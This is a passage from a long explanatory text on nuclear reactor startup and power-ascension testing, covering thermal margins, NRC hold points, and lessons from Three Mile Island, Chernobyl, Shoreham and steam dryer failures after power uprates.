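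The other margin is the linear heat rate, which is the heat produced by each metre of fuel rod. The more heat a metre produces, the hotter the centre of the pellets, because the heat has to travel outwards through a ceramic that conducts it poorly. A limit on the linear heat rate keeps the centre from melting. It also restricts how much heat the fuel has stored if the plant loses its coolant. The highest value in the core is

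peak linear heat rate = full-power average × peaking factor × fraction of full power

where the peaking factor is the ratio of the hottest spot to the average.

The numbers in this example are invented. A core averages 18 kilowatts per metre at full power. At the 50 percent plateau, the crew's map gives a peaking factor of 3.0, so the peak linear heat rate is 18 × 3.0 × 0.50, or 27 kilowatts per metre, which is below the limit of 50. At the hottest spot, the heat flux is 0.90 megawatts per square metre and the critical heat flux is 3.00, so the DNBR is 3.33, which is above the minimum of 1.30.

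| | 50% (measured) | 75% (next level) | 90% (trip) | 95% (trip) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak linear heat rate (kW/m) | 27.0 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 51.3 | at most 50 |
| Actual heat flux (MW/m²) | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.71 | |
| Critical heat flux (MW/m²) | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.33 | |
| DNBR | 3.33 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 1.36 | at least 1.30 |

The DNBR falls faster than power rises because a core at higher power also heats the water more, and hotter water lowers the critical heat flux. The ratio is 1.48 at 90 percent power. Scaling the 50 percent measurement of 3.33 by heat flux alone would give 1.85 (3.33 × 50/90), which overstates the margin.

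The core has ample margin at 75 percent power. With the trip at 90 percent it is within both limits, though it comes within 3 percent of the limit on linear heat rate. With the trip at 95 percent it would exceed that limit, so whether the plant may raise power depends on which of the two readings applies. The detector correction matters just as much. If detectors that read 46.5 percent at 50 percent power were left uncorrected, a trip set at 90 percent would allow about 52 kilowatts per metre.

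A core approved for 75 percent power may not be fit for 100. If the peaking factor stayed at 3.0, the hottest metre of fuel would produce 54 kilowatts at full power, and more at a trip set point above that. With the trip at 109 percent, the peaking factor could be no more than about 2.5. It may fall by itself, because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons where the fuel is hottest, or the crew may need to move control rods or wait for the xenon to settle. The crew maps the core again at 75 percent, and engineers repeat the projection with the new measurements.

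### Upsets that crews cause on purpose

Crews cause a series of faults, each at power levels the NRC suggests, because measurements at steady power can't show how the plant behaves when something fails.

| Upset | Suggested power |
|---|---|
| Loss of the turbine generator together with all power from outside the plant | 10 to 20 percent |
| Shutdown from outside the control room | at least 10 percent of generator load |
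| Sudden and gradual changes in electrical load | 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent |
| One strong control rod fully inserted, then returned | 50 percent |
| Loss of heating for the water that feeds the steam supply | 50 and 90 percent |
| Trip of the main coolant pumps | 100 percent |
| Turbine trip | 100 percent |
| Automatic closure of all the main steam isolation valves | 100 percent |
| Full load rejection (sudden disconnection of the generator from the grid) | 100 percent |

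When a plant loses its outside power, most designs lose the main coolant pumps and depend on backup equipment to remove decay heat. The power level must be high enough to produce enough decay heat for a meaningful test, but low enough that a failure would be manageable. At 15 percent power, the backup equipment has less than a sixth as much decay heat to remove as it would after an equally long run at full power.

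A rod test also needs intermediate power, because pushing in one rod lowers the power around it and raises it elsewhere, so the crew must start with spare thermal margin. In the AP1000 program, crews do a similar test, with one rod out of line with its group, at 30 to 50 percent power to keep the distortion within the limits on power peaking.

Some tests have to wait until full power because the fault they test is worse there. During a full load rejection, the turbine loses its load while steam is still flowing into it, and only the steam valves can stop it from speeding up. Suppose the spinning turbine and generator store as much energy as the plant produces in five seconds at full power. If the valves did nothing, the machine would speed up by nearly 10 percent in the first second at full power, but by only about 2.5 percent at quarter power, so a valve that closed half a second late might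 go unnoticed at 25 percent power. The NRC wants crews to disconnect the generator in the way that gives the highest credible overspeed, with the plant's own electrical system connected as it normally is at full power.

The reactor also has to get rid of heat that the turbine no longer takes. Bypass valves send steam straight to the condenser, which turns it back into water, but in most plants they can't take all of it. So the control system has to reduce the reactor's power quickly, or the protection system has to trip the reactor. The test checks whether pressures, temperatures and water levels change as predicted and nothing else goes wrong.

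A licensee may justify testing the steam isolation valves of a pressurized-water reactor at lower power, because closing them all at once at full power is hard on the plant. According to NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023), an inspection report on the first American AP1000, the licensee tested for loss of outside power at 25 and 50 percent. Those levels are above the range suggested in the NRC's guide, which allows changes to suit new designs. The licensee also shut the reactor down from a workstation outside the control room, in a test that required the reactor to stay stable for at least 30 minutes, and tripped the main generator by hand from 100 percent.

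A startup program involves many such events. Power Magazine reported more than 40 tests at various power levels at Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, including intentional trips of the reactor and of the turbine generator. Callaway's reactor tripped 16 times during its startup program. That total is hard to use as a measure of quality because some trips during startup are tests and others are faults.

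One test at 75 to 85 percent power covers a slower disturbance. If power shifts towards the top of the core, xenon there burns away faster than it forms, which raises power at the top further for some hours, until new xenon builds up and pushes it back down. In a large core, power can swing between top and bottom this way with a period of about a day. The NRC wants crews of pressurized-water reactors to show that they can control these swings. Results from a plant of essentially identical design can replace or supplement the test.

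### Why the predictions are realistic

Before each upset, engineers predict how the plant will respond. In an accident analysis they make pessimistic assumptions, such as slow rods, weak pumps and low flow, so that the real plant should do better than the calculation. For the startup tests, the NRC wants them to use real or expected values instead, including the measured temperatures and flows, the new core's actual feedback, the normal response times of the equipment and the plant's actual condition on the day.

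The comparison is meant to test the model, and a plant can do better than a pessimistic prediction even when the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew switches off the coolant pumps and engineers want to know how much flow remains after five seconds. Their best estimate is 75 percent, and the accident analysis assumes 65. The crew measures 68. That is three points above what the accident analysis assumes, but the flow is falling much faster than the engineers expected, and they need to know why. The pumps may have less spinning mass than the drawings show, or the model may treat friction wrongly, an error that would carry over into the accident calculations.

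No single prediction can be pessimistic for every purpose. Strong temperature feedback helps when the water heats up, because it lowers power, but does harm when the water suddenly cools, because it raises power. Analysts therefore assume weak feedback for some accidents and strong feedback for others, although the plant has only one value.

The crew still needs to compare results with both the accident analysis, to check that the plant is safe to continue, and the best estimate, to check that the engineers understand it. Reactor physics test specialists often distinguish an acceptance criterion, which is tied to the safety analysis, from a tighter review criterion, which prompts an investigation when a result differs from the prediction. In the 2022 edition of its standard, ISO moved its discussion of this distinction from an annex to the main text and stated that the standard uses only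 review criteria.

### Who approves, and what happens after a missed criterion

After each stage, the licensee's test team reviews the results and confirms whether testing can continue at the next level. Besides the individual tests, the NRC wants the team to consider any instability, unusual behavior in the core, radiation doses to workers, and releases to air and water. The required managers must then approve the increase.

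NRC staff have no vote at these hold points, though regulators in some other countries consent to the power increase at set levels. NRC inspectors witness parts of the tests, audit a selection of results, and check that the licensee has either found each result satisfactory or begun to correct the problem. For AP1000 plants, they review the procedures for at least four startup tests. They look for evidence that operations managers have reviewed and approved each procedure, whoever wrote it, and that the licensee's safety review committee has approved it where the plant's documents require that. As with the earlier test procedures, the inspectors' review doesn't count as approval.

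Between April and June 2023, while Vogtle Unit 3 went through its 25, 50 and 75 percent plateaus, three NRC inspectors covered four subjects. They watched a shutdown controlled from outside the control room and a trip from 100 percent power. They also reviewed the results of the test of the system that cuts reactor power quickly after a loss of load, and records showing that each fuel assembly was in the right place. They had no findings, but the power-reduction test may still have had problems, because the NRC's list of documents for it includes seven entries that appear to be the licensee's internal problem reports.

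A licensee's response to a missed criterion depends on the cause. If a relief valve opens at too high a pressure, technicians can reset it and repeat the test. If the core's power feedback differs from the design value by 15 percent and the criterion allowed 10, there is nothing to repair, so the designers have to redo the affected safety calculations with the measured value. If the plant still meets its limits, the licensee can accept the result and record why. If a measurement violates a technical specification, the operators have to take the action it prescribes, which may mean reducing power. The AP1000 program requires written procedures for resolving failed criteria and for passing a hold point.

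There are good reasons to leave these decisions to the licensee. Its staff know the plant best and have access to the designers, and they and their employer would be the first to suffer from a damaged core. But the licensee also loses money when power increases are delayed. A plant that can produce 1,100 megawatts of electricity but waits at 50 percent loses about half a million dollars a day in sales, if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. Acceptance criteria written in advance are the main protection against the pressure to move on. They work best when they are numbers, because a team can more easily persuade itself that a small oscillation isn't an instability than that a reading of 51.3 is below a limit of 50.

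### The startup report

The licensee summarizes the completed test program in a startup report. The NRC wants the report to describe each test's method and objectives, compare the data with the acceptance criteria, and give the plant's response to major upsets such as reactor and turbine trips. The licensee should also list the design and construction faults that the tests uncovered, with the repairs and their schedule, unless it has already reported them. If it accepted a system that didn't match predictions or requirements, it has to justify that decision.

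Callaway's technical specifications required such a report, and Union Electric, the owner, produced it in March 1985, about three months after the plant entered service. Adam and colleagues gave the objectives, criteria and results of each procedure. For example, the boron concentration at the end of fuel loading had to be between 2,000 and 2,150 parts per million, and it was 2,119.

An outside reader can use a report in this form to check the licensee's judgment test by test. But the report comes after the plant has reached full power, so it can't prevent a poor decision at 50 percent power. It can still help the NRC with later oversight, the engineers of the next plant, and the plant's own staff, who can compare later readings with the first ones to notice when equipment is wearing out.

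### When a slow ascent is a warning

Although the program has many stops, the NRC wants power ascension to be "orderly and expeditious". It warns that failure to finish within a reasonable time may indicate weaknesses in the licensee's operation and maintenance or basic problems in the design. A plant that repeatedly returns to the same plateau may have a fault that nobody yet understands.

The NRC doesn't define a reasonable time, and the total length is not very informative without a breakdown by stage. Callaway took 173 days from the start of fuel loading to full power, nearly twice the three months that the NRC gives as a typical minimum. But 111 of those days came before the first criticality, when the core was producing almost no heat, and the other 62 came between criticality and full power. By the time the plant was released for normal operation, its reactor had been critical for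 1,615 hours and had produced as much heat as it would in about 26 days at full power.

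## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: tests added, skipped and ignored

Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when its feedwater pumps stopped on March 28, 1979. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, leaving only decay heat to remove. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. An instrument misled the operators into thinking the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were drawing in steam with the water, and the operators switched them off too. The operators expected water to keep circulating without the pumps, but steam had collected in the pipes and blocked the flow. About half the core melted.

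For the first eight minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, valves in the backup feedwater lines were shut, probably because a crew had forgotten to reopen them after a test two days before. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same designer, and operators there had cut back the emergency water, as they later did at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was new and running at about 9 percent power. An operator closed off the leak after some 20 minutes, and the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at the design company then urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time. The industry therefore got almost no benefit from the fault having appeared at low power, when it could do little harm.

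### Cooling a core without pumps

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC drew up a long list of changes. Under item I.G.1, it asked applicants for new licences to run a special startup test program at no more than 5 percent power. The program was meant to produce technical information that the normal startup tests didn't, and to give operators extra training. According to the NRC's *Task I.G*, the agency planned to decide on the tests case by case. For pressurized-water reactors, most of them involved cooling the core with the pumps off.

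Water can circulate without pumps because hot water is lighter than cold. The steam generators stand higher than the core, so the column of hot water rising from the core weighs less than the column of cooled water coming back down, and the difference pushes water around the loop. The push is proportional to the temperature difference ΔT between the columns. Friction holds the water back and grows roughly as the square of the flow W. The heat that the water carries away, P, is proportional to W × ΔT. Together these give

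W² ∝ ΔT and P ∝ W × ΔT, so W ∝ P^(1/3) and ΔT ∝ P^(2/3)

If the heat falls to an eighth, the flow halves and the temperature difference falls to a quarter. Natural circulation therefore adjusts itself as decay heat fades, and it has the most heat to remove right after the trip. If pumped water warms by 35°C as it passes through the core at full power, and the natural flow at 3 percent power is 4 percent of the pumped flow, the naturally circulating water warms by about 26°C, three-quarters of the full-power rise. This assumes that the loop is full of water. Steam at the loop's highest point can break the water column and stop the flow, as it did at Three Mile Island.

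A new reactor has no decay heat to practise on, so crews used the chain reaction as a substitute. At about 3 percent power, a core the size of the one at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, produces about 100 megawatts. By the decay-heat formula given earlier, the same core would give off about that much heat 20 seconds after a trip from a long run at full power. Using the chain reaction was also safer, because a trip would have left the crew with hardly any heat to remove.

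### What Sequoyah and North Anna did in 1980

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs Sequoyah, was the first to try such a program. TVA's January 1980 proposal, recorded in NRC's *Forwards ten special tests proposed for Unit 1 low-power test program* (1980), included a warning that the numbers in the precautions and acceptance criteria still had to be checked by analysis.

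In TVA's *Special Test 1*, the crew held the reactor at about 3 percent power by hand and shut off all four main coolant pumps. They had to show that natural circulation could remove the heat, that the automatic controls kept pressure within limits while the pumps coasted down, and that they could manage the feedwater. Every operating shift had to do the test, but the data had to be collected only once. In later tests, crews simulated the loss of all alternating-current power, from sources inside and outside the plant, and started natural circulation from still water.

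Another test checked whether boron would mix through the system without the pumps. Operators add boron after a shutdown to hold k down as the core cools. The pumps normally mix it quickly, but without them it might stay in one part of the system, leaving less in the core than the operators thought. TVA's *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant Natural Circulation Test* describes how the crew fed in borated water at 2.7 gallons a minute for two hours, with the reactor at about 2.5 percent power and the water circulating naturally. This added 324 gallons to a system that holds tens of thousands. The crew also had to cool and depressurize the plant under natural circulation.

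The NRC had required TVA to show that the boron would mix well enough. TVA had first planned to rely on tests at Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, but then told the NRC that its own test met the requirement. That was fortunate, since Diablo Canyon's first reactor didn't reach criticality until 1984.

At North Anna 2, the owner proposed nine tests at up to 5 percent power. With the pumps off, the plant would be outside some of its ordinary operating limits, so the NRC granted specific exceptions for the low-power program only. Its staff first reviewed the possible accidents and identified those that the plant's existing safety analysis already covered. An inspector later found an error in the table of exceptions. On July 3, 1980, the NRC amended the licence to allow operation below 5 percent power, and testing began soon after. Each licensed operator was to take part in one natural-circulation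 test and watch two others.

The plant's test procedure in *Natural Circulation with Simulated Loss of Power Conditions* (Kann, 1980) has a cover form for the safety committee. The committee had to tick yes or no to an "Unreviewed Safety Question" and then approve, reject or amend the procedure. Under the rules of the time, if the committee ticked yes, the company needed the NRC's approval before running the test.

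NRC's *TMI-2 Action Plan Item I.G.1*, a letter to another utility, names Sequoyah 1, North Anna 2 and Salem 2 as the plants that had done the tests. Because these programs had succeeded, NRC staff wanted more natural-circulation training at later plants. The results are good evidence that water in a full loop of this design circulates without pumps at 2 or 3 percent power and that crews can control it. They are much weaker evidence about steam in the pipes, which was the problem at Three Mile Island. Crews ran some tests with the water closer to boiling than usual, but filling the pipes with steam on purpose would have broken the rule against unanalysed tests.

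The NRC exempted a sister unit from the program if the first unit had completed it and all the licensed operators had taken part, as it did for Sequoyah 2 and McGuire 2. By 1983, nobody had defined a comparable program for boiling-water reactors. Their owners argued that similar tests would teach nothing new, which was reasonable because these reactors normally boil water in the core and can run at partial power without pumps.

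### A licence that stops at 5 percent

All these tests took place under a low-power licence. Under 10 CFR 50.57(c), a company whose application is still before a hearing may ask for permission to run low-power tests, which the rule defines as operation at up to 1 percent of full power. It may also ask for permission for further operation short of full power. The usual low-power limit of 5 percent comes from the NRC's emergency-planning rule, 10 CFR 50.47(d).

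The licensee's own managers decide whether to raise power at most hold points, but the government decided whether Sequoyah could go above 5 percent. NRC's *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (1980) is the letter of February 29, 1980, that allowed TVA to load fuel and test at low power. Neither the agency nor its independent advisory committee on reactor safeguards had finished reviewing the plant for full power. TVA offered the special tests partly to make use of the wait. On September 16, 200 days after the letter, the NRC's commissioners approved the licence that replaced it. Newer plants with combined licences have no such stop. Once the NRC has found that the plant meets its ITAAC, the licensee can go from fuel loading to full power on the same licence.

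The NRC could enforce the legal stop by keeping a plant below it or withdrawing its permission. Diablo Canyon's owner received a low-power licence in September 1981. Within days, engineers found that the company had used the wrong drawings when calculating how pipe supports would withstand an earthquake. The NRC suspended the licence that November, before any fuel was loaded.

Companies and opponents also fought over which safety rules applied below 5 percent power. In 1983 a crankshaft broke during testing of the emergency diesel generators at Shoreham, a boiling-water reactor on Long Island, New York. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, still asked for a low-power licence, arguing that a core at 5 percent power produces so little decay heat that the plant could do without the generators for a while. The physics was sound, but the commissioners ruled in 1984 that section 50.57(c)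 doesn't waive the requirement for emergency power. A company that wanted to test without it had to qualify for an exemption.

### What low-power testing cost at Shoreham

Shoreham's bigger problem by then was that Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate the area safely in an accident and had refused to take part in emergency planning. The state's governor backed the county. Without a workable plan, the plant might never get a full-power licence. The NRC nevertheless licensed it in July 1985 to operate at up to 5 percent of full power, and a federal appeals court declined to halt the tests.

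Opponents had warned that testing would make a clean plant radioactive for no benefit, and they were right. The company ran the reactor at low power on and off until 1987, for a total equal to about two days at full power, or 40 days at 5 percent. The NRC issued a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which it sold to a state agency for one dollar. The agency finished decommissioning it in 1994 at a cost of about $186 million, and had to pay another utility to take the barely used fuel.

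A rough calculation gives the odds at which early testing pays. Suppose that finding faults during the wait for a full-power licence would save $90 million in interest and lost sales, and that contaminating a plant which never opens costs $186 million. Early testing is worth it if

p × 90 > (1 − p) × 186

where p is the chance that the plant will eventually run. That requires a p above 0.67. The $90 million is invented, and some of Shoreham's bill would have arisen anyway, so the threshold is only a guide. For most plants with a low-power licence, p was well above it. At Shoreham in 1985, with the county and the state both opposed, it's hard to see how anyone could have put it that high. The company asked for the test and the NRC allowed it, but Long Island's electricity customers carried much of the cost.

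### The restart of Three Mile Island 1

Three Mile Island's undamaged first unit was shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC ordered its owner to keep it shut. Hearings about the equipment, the training and the company's honesty went on for years. The commissioners voted four to one for a restart in May 1985. After a final court challenge, the reactor went critical again on October 3, 1985, six and a half years after the accident.

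Unit 1 had entered service in 1974, so the doubts about restarting it concerned its idle equipment and an organization that had retrained its crews and replaced many of its managers, rather than the reactor's design. The company raised power in stages over about three months. At set levels it had to wait for NRC staff to agree before continuing, which was a stricter requirement than an ordinary hold point.

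The long shutdown had also restored much of the protection that a new plant gets from starting at low power. After six and a half years the iodine-131 was gone and hardly any decay heat was left, although the older fuel still held most of its cesium-137.

### Chernobyl: a test left out

On April 26, 1986, a power surge destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine during a test that engineers had skipped when the unit entered service. They changed the test's conditions that night, and they had earlier failed to act on a dangerous result from the unit's startup program. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, covers all three failures. It revises the group's 1986 findings, which relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators, and includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that examined the plant's records.

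The reactor was an RBMK, a type in which blocks of graphite slow the neutrons and water boils in about 1,660 separate tubes. Because the water mainly absorbs neutrons rather than slowing them, k can rise when it turns to steam. The size of this effect depended on the age of the core, because designers put extra absorbers into a fresh core and let operators remove them as the fuel burned up. The commission gave measurements of the effect from three reactor units, on a scale where 1 is the rise in k at which a reactor no longer needs the neutrons that fission releases late to sustain its chain reaction.

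| Unit | Extra absorbers in the core | Effect of steam on k |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1, early | 211 | −0.22 |
| Leningrad 1, later | 32 | +5.1 |
| Chernobyl 1, early | 215 | −0.16 |
| Chernobyl 1, later | 39 | +4.9 |
| Chernobyl 2, early | 179 | −0.38 |
| Chernobyl 2, later | 40 | +5.3 |

Because a startup program tests a fresh core, it would have found no problem with an RBMK on this point, but that result would have been out of date within a few years.

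Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of whether its turbine could keep generating electricity for some of the emergency cooling pumps as it ran down. The design relied on this if a large pipe broke and the plant lost outside power at the same moment. Engineers had tried it at Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. Further trials with modified equipment followed in 1984 and 1985, and the next was in April 1986. The commission wrote that such tests belong in the program before a plant goes into operation.

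A hold point that required a successful rundown before commercial service would have forced the plant either to fix the generator in 1983 or to show that the pumps could manage without it. The test would also have been run on a new core, when steam slightly lowered k and the core was in about its safest state. When the plant ran the test in April 1986, after 28 months of operation, only one extra absorber remained and the core was close to its most dangerous state.

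### A test changed on the night

The commission regarded the rundown as a test of the whole unit, because it changed the power supply to essential systems and required crews to interfere with the protection system. The plant's managers didn't get approval for it from the designers or the regulator, and Soviet rules didn't require them to. The program called for running the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, or 22 percent of full power.

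| Time | Event | Reactor power (MW of heat) |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power | 3,200 |
| 14:00 | Crew disconnects the emergency cooling system; the grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay | about 1,600 |
| 23:10 | Power reduction resumes | |
| April 26, 00:28 | Power drops while an operator switches control systems | 500, then 30 |
| 01:03 | Power steadies | 200 |
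| 01:23:04 | Crew shuts off steam to the turbine and the test begins | 200 |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the emergency shutdown button | 200 |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms for a fast rise in power | above 530 |
| 01:23:49 | Signal that a fuel tube has burst | |

To raise power after the drop, the operators had to overcome the xenon that had built up, so they pulled out control rods until the equivalent of about eight remained in the core. The plant's rules required an immediate shutdown at 15. The control room had no instrument showing the equivalent number of rods remaining, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, so the crew probably didn't know the value. The number had already fallen to 13.2 on the morning of April 25, and the unit had kept running.

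When the crew couldn't get back to 700 megawatts, they ran the test at 200. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the crew "did not stop and think", but they also withdrew some of their earlier criticism. No rule had forbidden operation below 700 megawatts, although one should have. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling, and the disconnection played no part in the accident.

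Experts still disagree about what set off the surge. The advisers thought that the slowing pumps had let more steam form, which started the rise in k. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, rejected this in Nuclear Engineering International. He replied that the flow fell by only 10 percent in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator compensated. The commission's reading of the records supports him, since it found no increase in power before the operator pressed the button. It could not establish why the operator pressed it.

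A hold point would have helped at Chernobyl only if it had come early enough. Suppose the procedure had allowed the test to start only at 700 megawatts and had required someone outside the control room to approve any change. At 00:28, with the reactor at 30 megawatts, the crew would have had to leave it shut down for about a day while the xenon decayed. By 01:03, shutting down may no longer have been safe. The commission believed that after about 00:30 the emergency system could not have stopped the reactor without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the crew had called off the test at 01:00 and pressed the emergency shutdown button, they might have destroyed the reactor twenty minutes earlier.

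By the commission's account, an RBMK could have reached a similar state without the test, within about an hour of an automatic power reduction from full power, and shutting it down could then have had the same result. Low power was part of the danger, whereas the NRC could assume that keeping a new American reactor at 5 percent power reduced the danger. The designers had no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power.

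### A result that nobody acted on

The emergency button made things worse because of the control rods' design. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose at the bottom of the core before the absorber reached it. At 0.4 metres a second, the rods needed about three seconds to clear that water, and the first alarms came three seconds after the operator pressed the button.

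The size of the effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. According to calculations made after the accident, the shutdown system was highly effective with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core. With 15, it had done little after six seconds, and with seven, it was still speeding up the chain reaction after eight seconds.

Test crews had found the effect in November and December 1983, during the first low-power physics tests of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and of Chernobyl 4, the reactor that later exploded. The startup commissions proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods and redesigning the rods to remove the lower water column. The institute in charge of the reactor's physics warned that a trip at half power could raise k, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

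In February 1984 the chief designer wrote that no more than 150 of the 211 rods should ever be fully out. The plants never put the limit into their operating procedures, and it was apparently forgotten. It was a poor limit, since it would have let the reactor run with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core. According to the IAEA's advisers, it was widely believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. Operators thought the number of rods in the core was a matter of keeping the power evenly spread, and weren't told that it determined whether the emergency system would work.

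After the 1983 finding, a hold point could have kept the reactor below a few percent power until someone had changed the rods or written a sound limit into the procedures. That would have required someone with the authority to refuse a power increase and a reason to use it. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. To refuse, it would have had to delay that ministry's own reactor at the end of construction, over an effect that the ministry's engineers expected never to matter.

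Even a firm stop at Chernobyl 4 would have left the older RBMKs running with the same control rods. A hold point applies to one plant, so warnings about a design fault also have to reach every plant that shares it. That did not happen after an accident at Leningrad 1 in 1975. The official explanation was a badly made fuel tube, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real causes.

The designers announced their main remedies less than a month and a half after the explosion, including extra absorbers, a new minimum of 30 rods, and a ban on pulling most of the rods all the way out. The plants later received redesigned rods and a fast shutdown system that acts within 2.5 seconds. The commission found that engineers had made clear proposals before the accident for longer rods and a separate fast shutdown system.

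## Faults that appeared only near full power

At Chernobyl, the dangerous effect of steam grew as the core aged. Some American boiling-water reactors had a different fault, which grew with power. It appeared only after the owners had raised power above the original limit, so the original startup programs could not have found it.

A plant's owner can ask the NRC for a power uprate, a licence amendment that lets the reactor produce more heat. An "extended" uprate raises heat output by up to about 20 percent. Engineers usually got the extra heat by spreading power more evenly across the core, so that the average fuel rod produced more while the hottest stayed within its limits. The reactor's pressure stayed the same, so the extra steam had to move faster through the same pipes.

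### Broken dryers at Quad Cities

Quad Cities is a plant in Illinois with two boiling-water reactors, then owned by Exelon. Its uprate raised each reactor's output by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. Exelon and the NRC's staff treated earlier uprates at three other plants as precedents. Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002.

The failed part was the steam dryer, a large metal structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam before it enters the four main steam lines. In June 2002 a cover plate broke off Unit 2's dryer, and the flow swept pieces of the plate down a steam line. According to NRC (2004), the cause was high-cycle fatigue, which is cracking after a very large number of small bends. Exelon recovered the pieces and fitted thicker plates with stronger welds.

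Less than a year later the dryer failed again. According to NRC (2003), the plant's staff noticed more water than usual in the steam on May 6, 2003. By May 28 the water had passed 0.35 percent, and the operators reduced power. They shut the reactor down two weeks later and found cracks about 90 inches long, broken braces and three cracked tie bars. Returning to the old power level had not brought the moisture back to normal because the cracks were already there. In *Reactor Shutdown due to Degraded Reactor Steam Dryer* (2003), Exelon attributed the damage to the higher steam speed.

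Unit 1 showed the same symptoms that October. Its dryer had lost a piece of plate about 6.5 by 9 inches and half an inch thick. Exelon searched for the piece but did not find it. Marks on the impeller of a coolant pump suggested that it had passed through the pump and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve, which, unlike the dryer, protects the reactor from excess pressure. The following March, after Unit 2 had run for about eight more months at the higher power, inspectors found many new signs of cracking in its repaired dryer, according to NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004).

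The NRC thought loose parts were very unlikely to prevent a safe shutdown. It also admitted that licensees and its own staff had paid less attention to parts without a safety function when plants prepared to run above their original power. A speaker at a meeting the NRC transcribed recalled that concern about higher flow had been mostly about corrosion, not vibration and cracking.

### A tone from the valve branches

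The relief valves sit on short, closed pipes that branch off the main steam lines. Steam rushing past the mouth of a branch sheds small vortices at a steady rate, and the steam inside the branch has its own natural frequency. *Potential Adverse Flow Effects at Nuclear Power Plants* (Sekerak, 2008) describes how the vortices and the steam in the branch reinforce each other when their frequencies match, producing a tone. The resulting pressure waves travel through the steam line back to the reactor vessel and strike the dryer from the line's inlet, which acts as a loudspeaker.

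Two formulas give the steam speed at which this happens. Vortices form at a rate of about S × V / d, where V is the steam's speed, d is the width of the branch and S is a number that depends on the shape of the opening. The branch's natural pitch is c / 4L, where c is the speed of sound in steam and L is the length of the branch. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. The branch is 0.8 metres long and 0.15 metres wide, sound travels at 490 metres a second, S is 0.4, and steam moves at 50 metres a second at the old full power. The branch's pitch is then 153 cycles a second.

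| Power (percent of old limit) | Steam speed (m/s) | Vortices per second | Ordinary buffeting (percent of that at old limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0 | 67 | 25 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 100 | 56 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 133 | 100 |
| 115 | 57.5 | 153 | 132 |
| 117.8 | 58.9 | 157 | 139 |

The last column shows why measurements at lower power did not reveal the problem. The force of ordinary buffeting grows as the square of the steam's speed, so an engineer who had measured it at 50, 75 and 100 percent would predict a rise of 39 percent at the uprated power. That prediction would be right for the buffeting but would omit the tone, which begins somewhere between 100 and 115 percent. Smaller steps below 100 percent would not have helped, because the tone is absent there. The earlier uprates did not rule out the tone either, because its threshold depends on each plant's branches and steam speeds.

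The threshold is also hard to calculate in advance. If S in the example is 0.42 instead of 0.40, the tone is strongest at 109 percent power. If S is 0.38, it is strongest at 121 percent, which is above the uprated power. In practice, small features of the opening make differences this large. In comments on the NRC's draft guidance, engineers from a utility and two engineering firms recommended short branches and wide openings with rounded edges as proven ways to avoid the resonance.

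The loudness of the tone is harder to predict than its pitch. A small model filled with air can reproduce the pitch if the ratio of flow speed to sound speed is right, but the friction and other losses that limit loudness do not shrink in proportion. Engineers then have to work out how strongly the pressure waves bend each part of the dryer, which depends on the dryer's natural frequencies and how quickly its vibrations die away. *Vermont Yankee Extended Power Uprate* (2006), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, noted that calculations for another plant's dryer gave a margin below the level at which fatigue would break it, but called the validation of these methods "poor".

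### Limit curves at Vermont Yankee

That other plant was Vermont Yankee, a single boiling-water reactor. Its owner, Entergy, wanted to raise its power from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts, or 120 percent of the original level. The advisers recommended approval anyway, because Entergy would watch for the pressure waves as it raised power. Entergy had also stiffened the dryer and promised to inspect it in each of the next three outages. The advisers agreed that Entergy need not repeat tests of large upsets, such as closing all the main steam isolation valves, because these would not directly test the changed systems.

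Cracks in the dryer could take too long to appear for a short hold to reveal them. At 153 cycles a second, a part bends 13 million times a day, yet Quad Cities 2 had run for about three months before its first cover plate came off, so its dryer would have seemed sound after a hold of a few days. Entergy instead measured the pressure waves that cause the cracks, using strain gauges glued to the steam lines. The pipe stretches very slightly as each wave passes. One computer model converts that stretching into pressure on the dryer, and a second converts the pressure into stress in the metal. In a submission to the NRC, Entergy promised 32 additional gauges to improve the accuracy.

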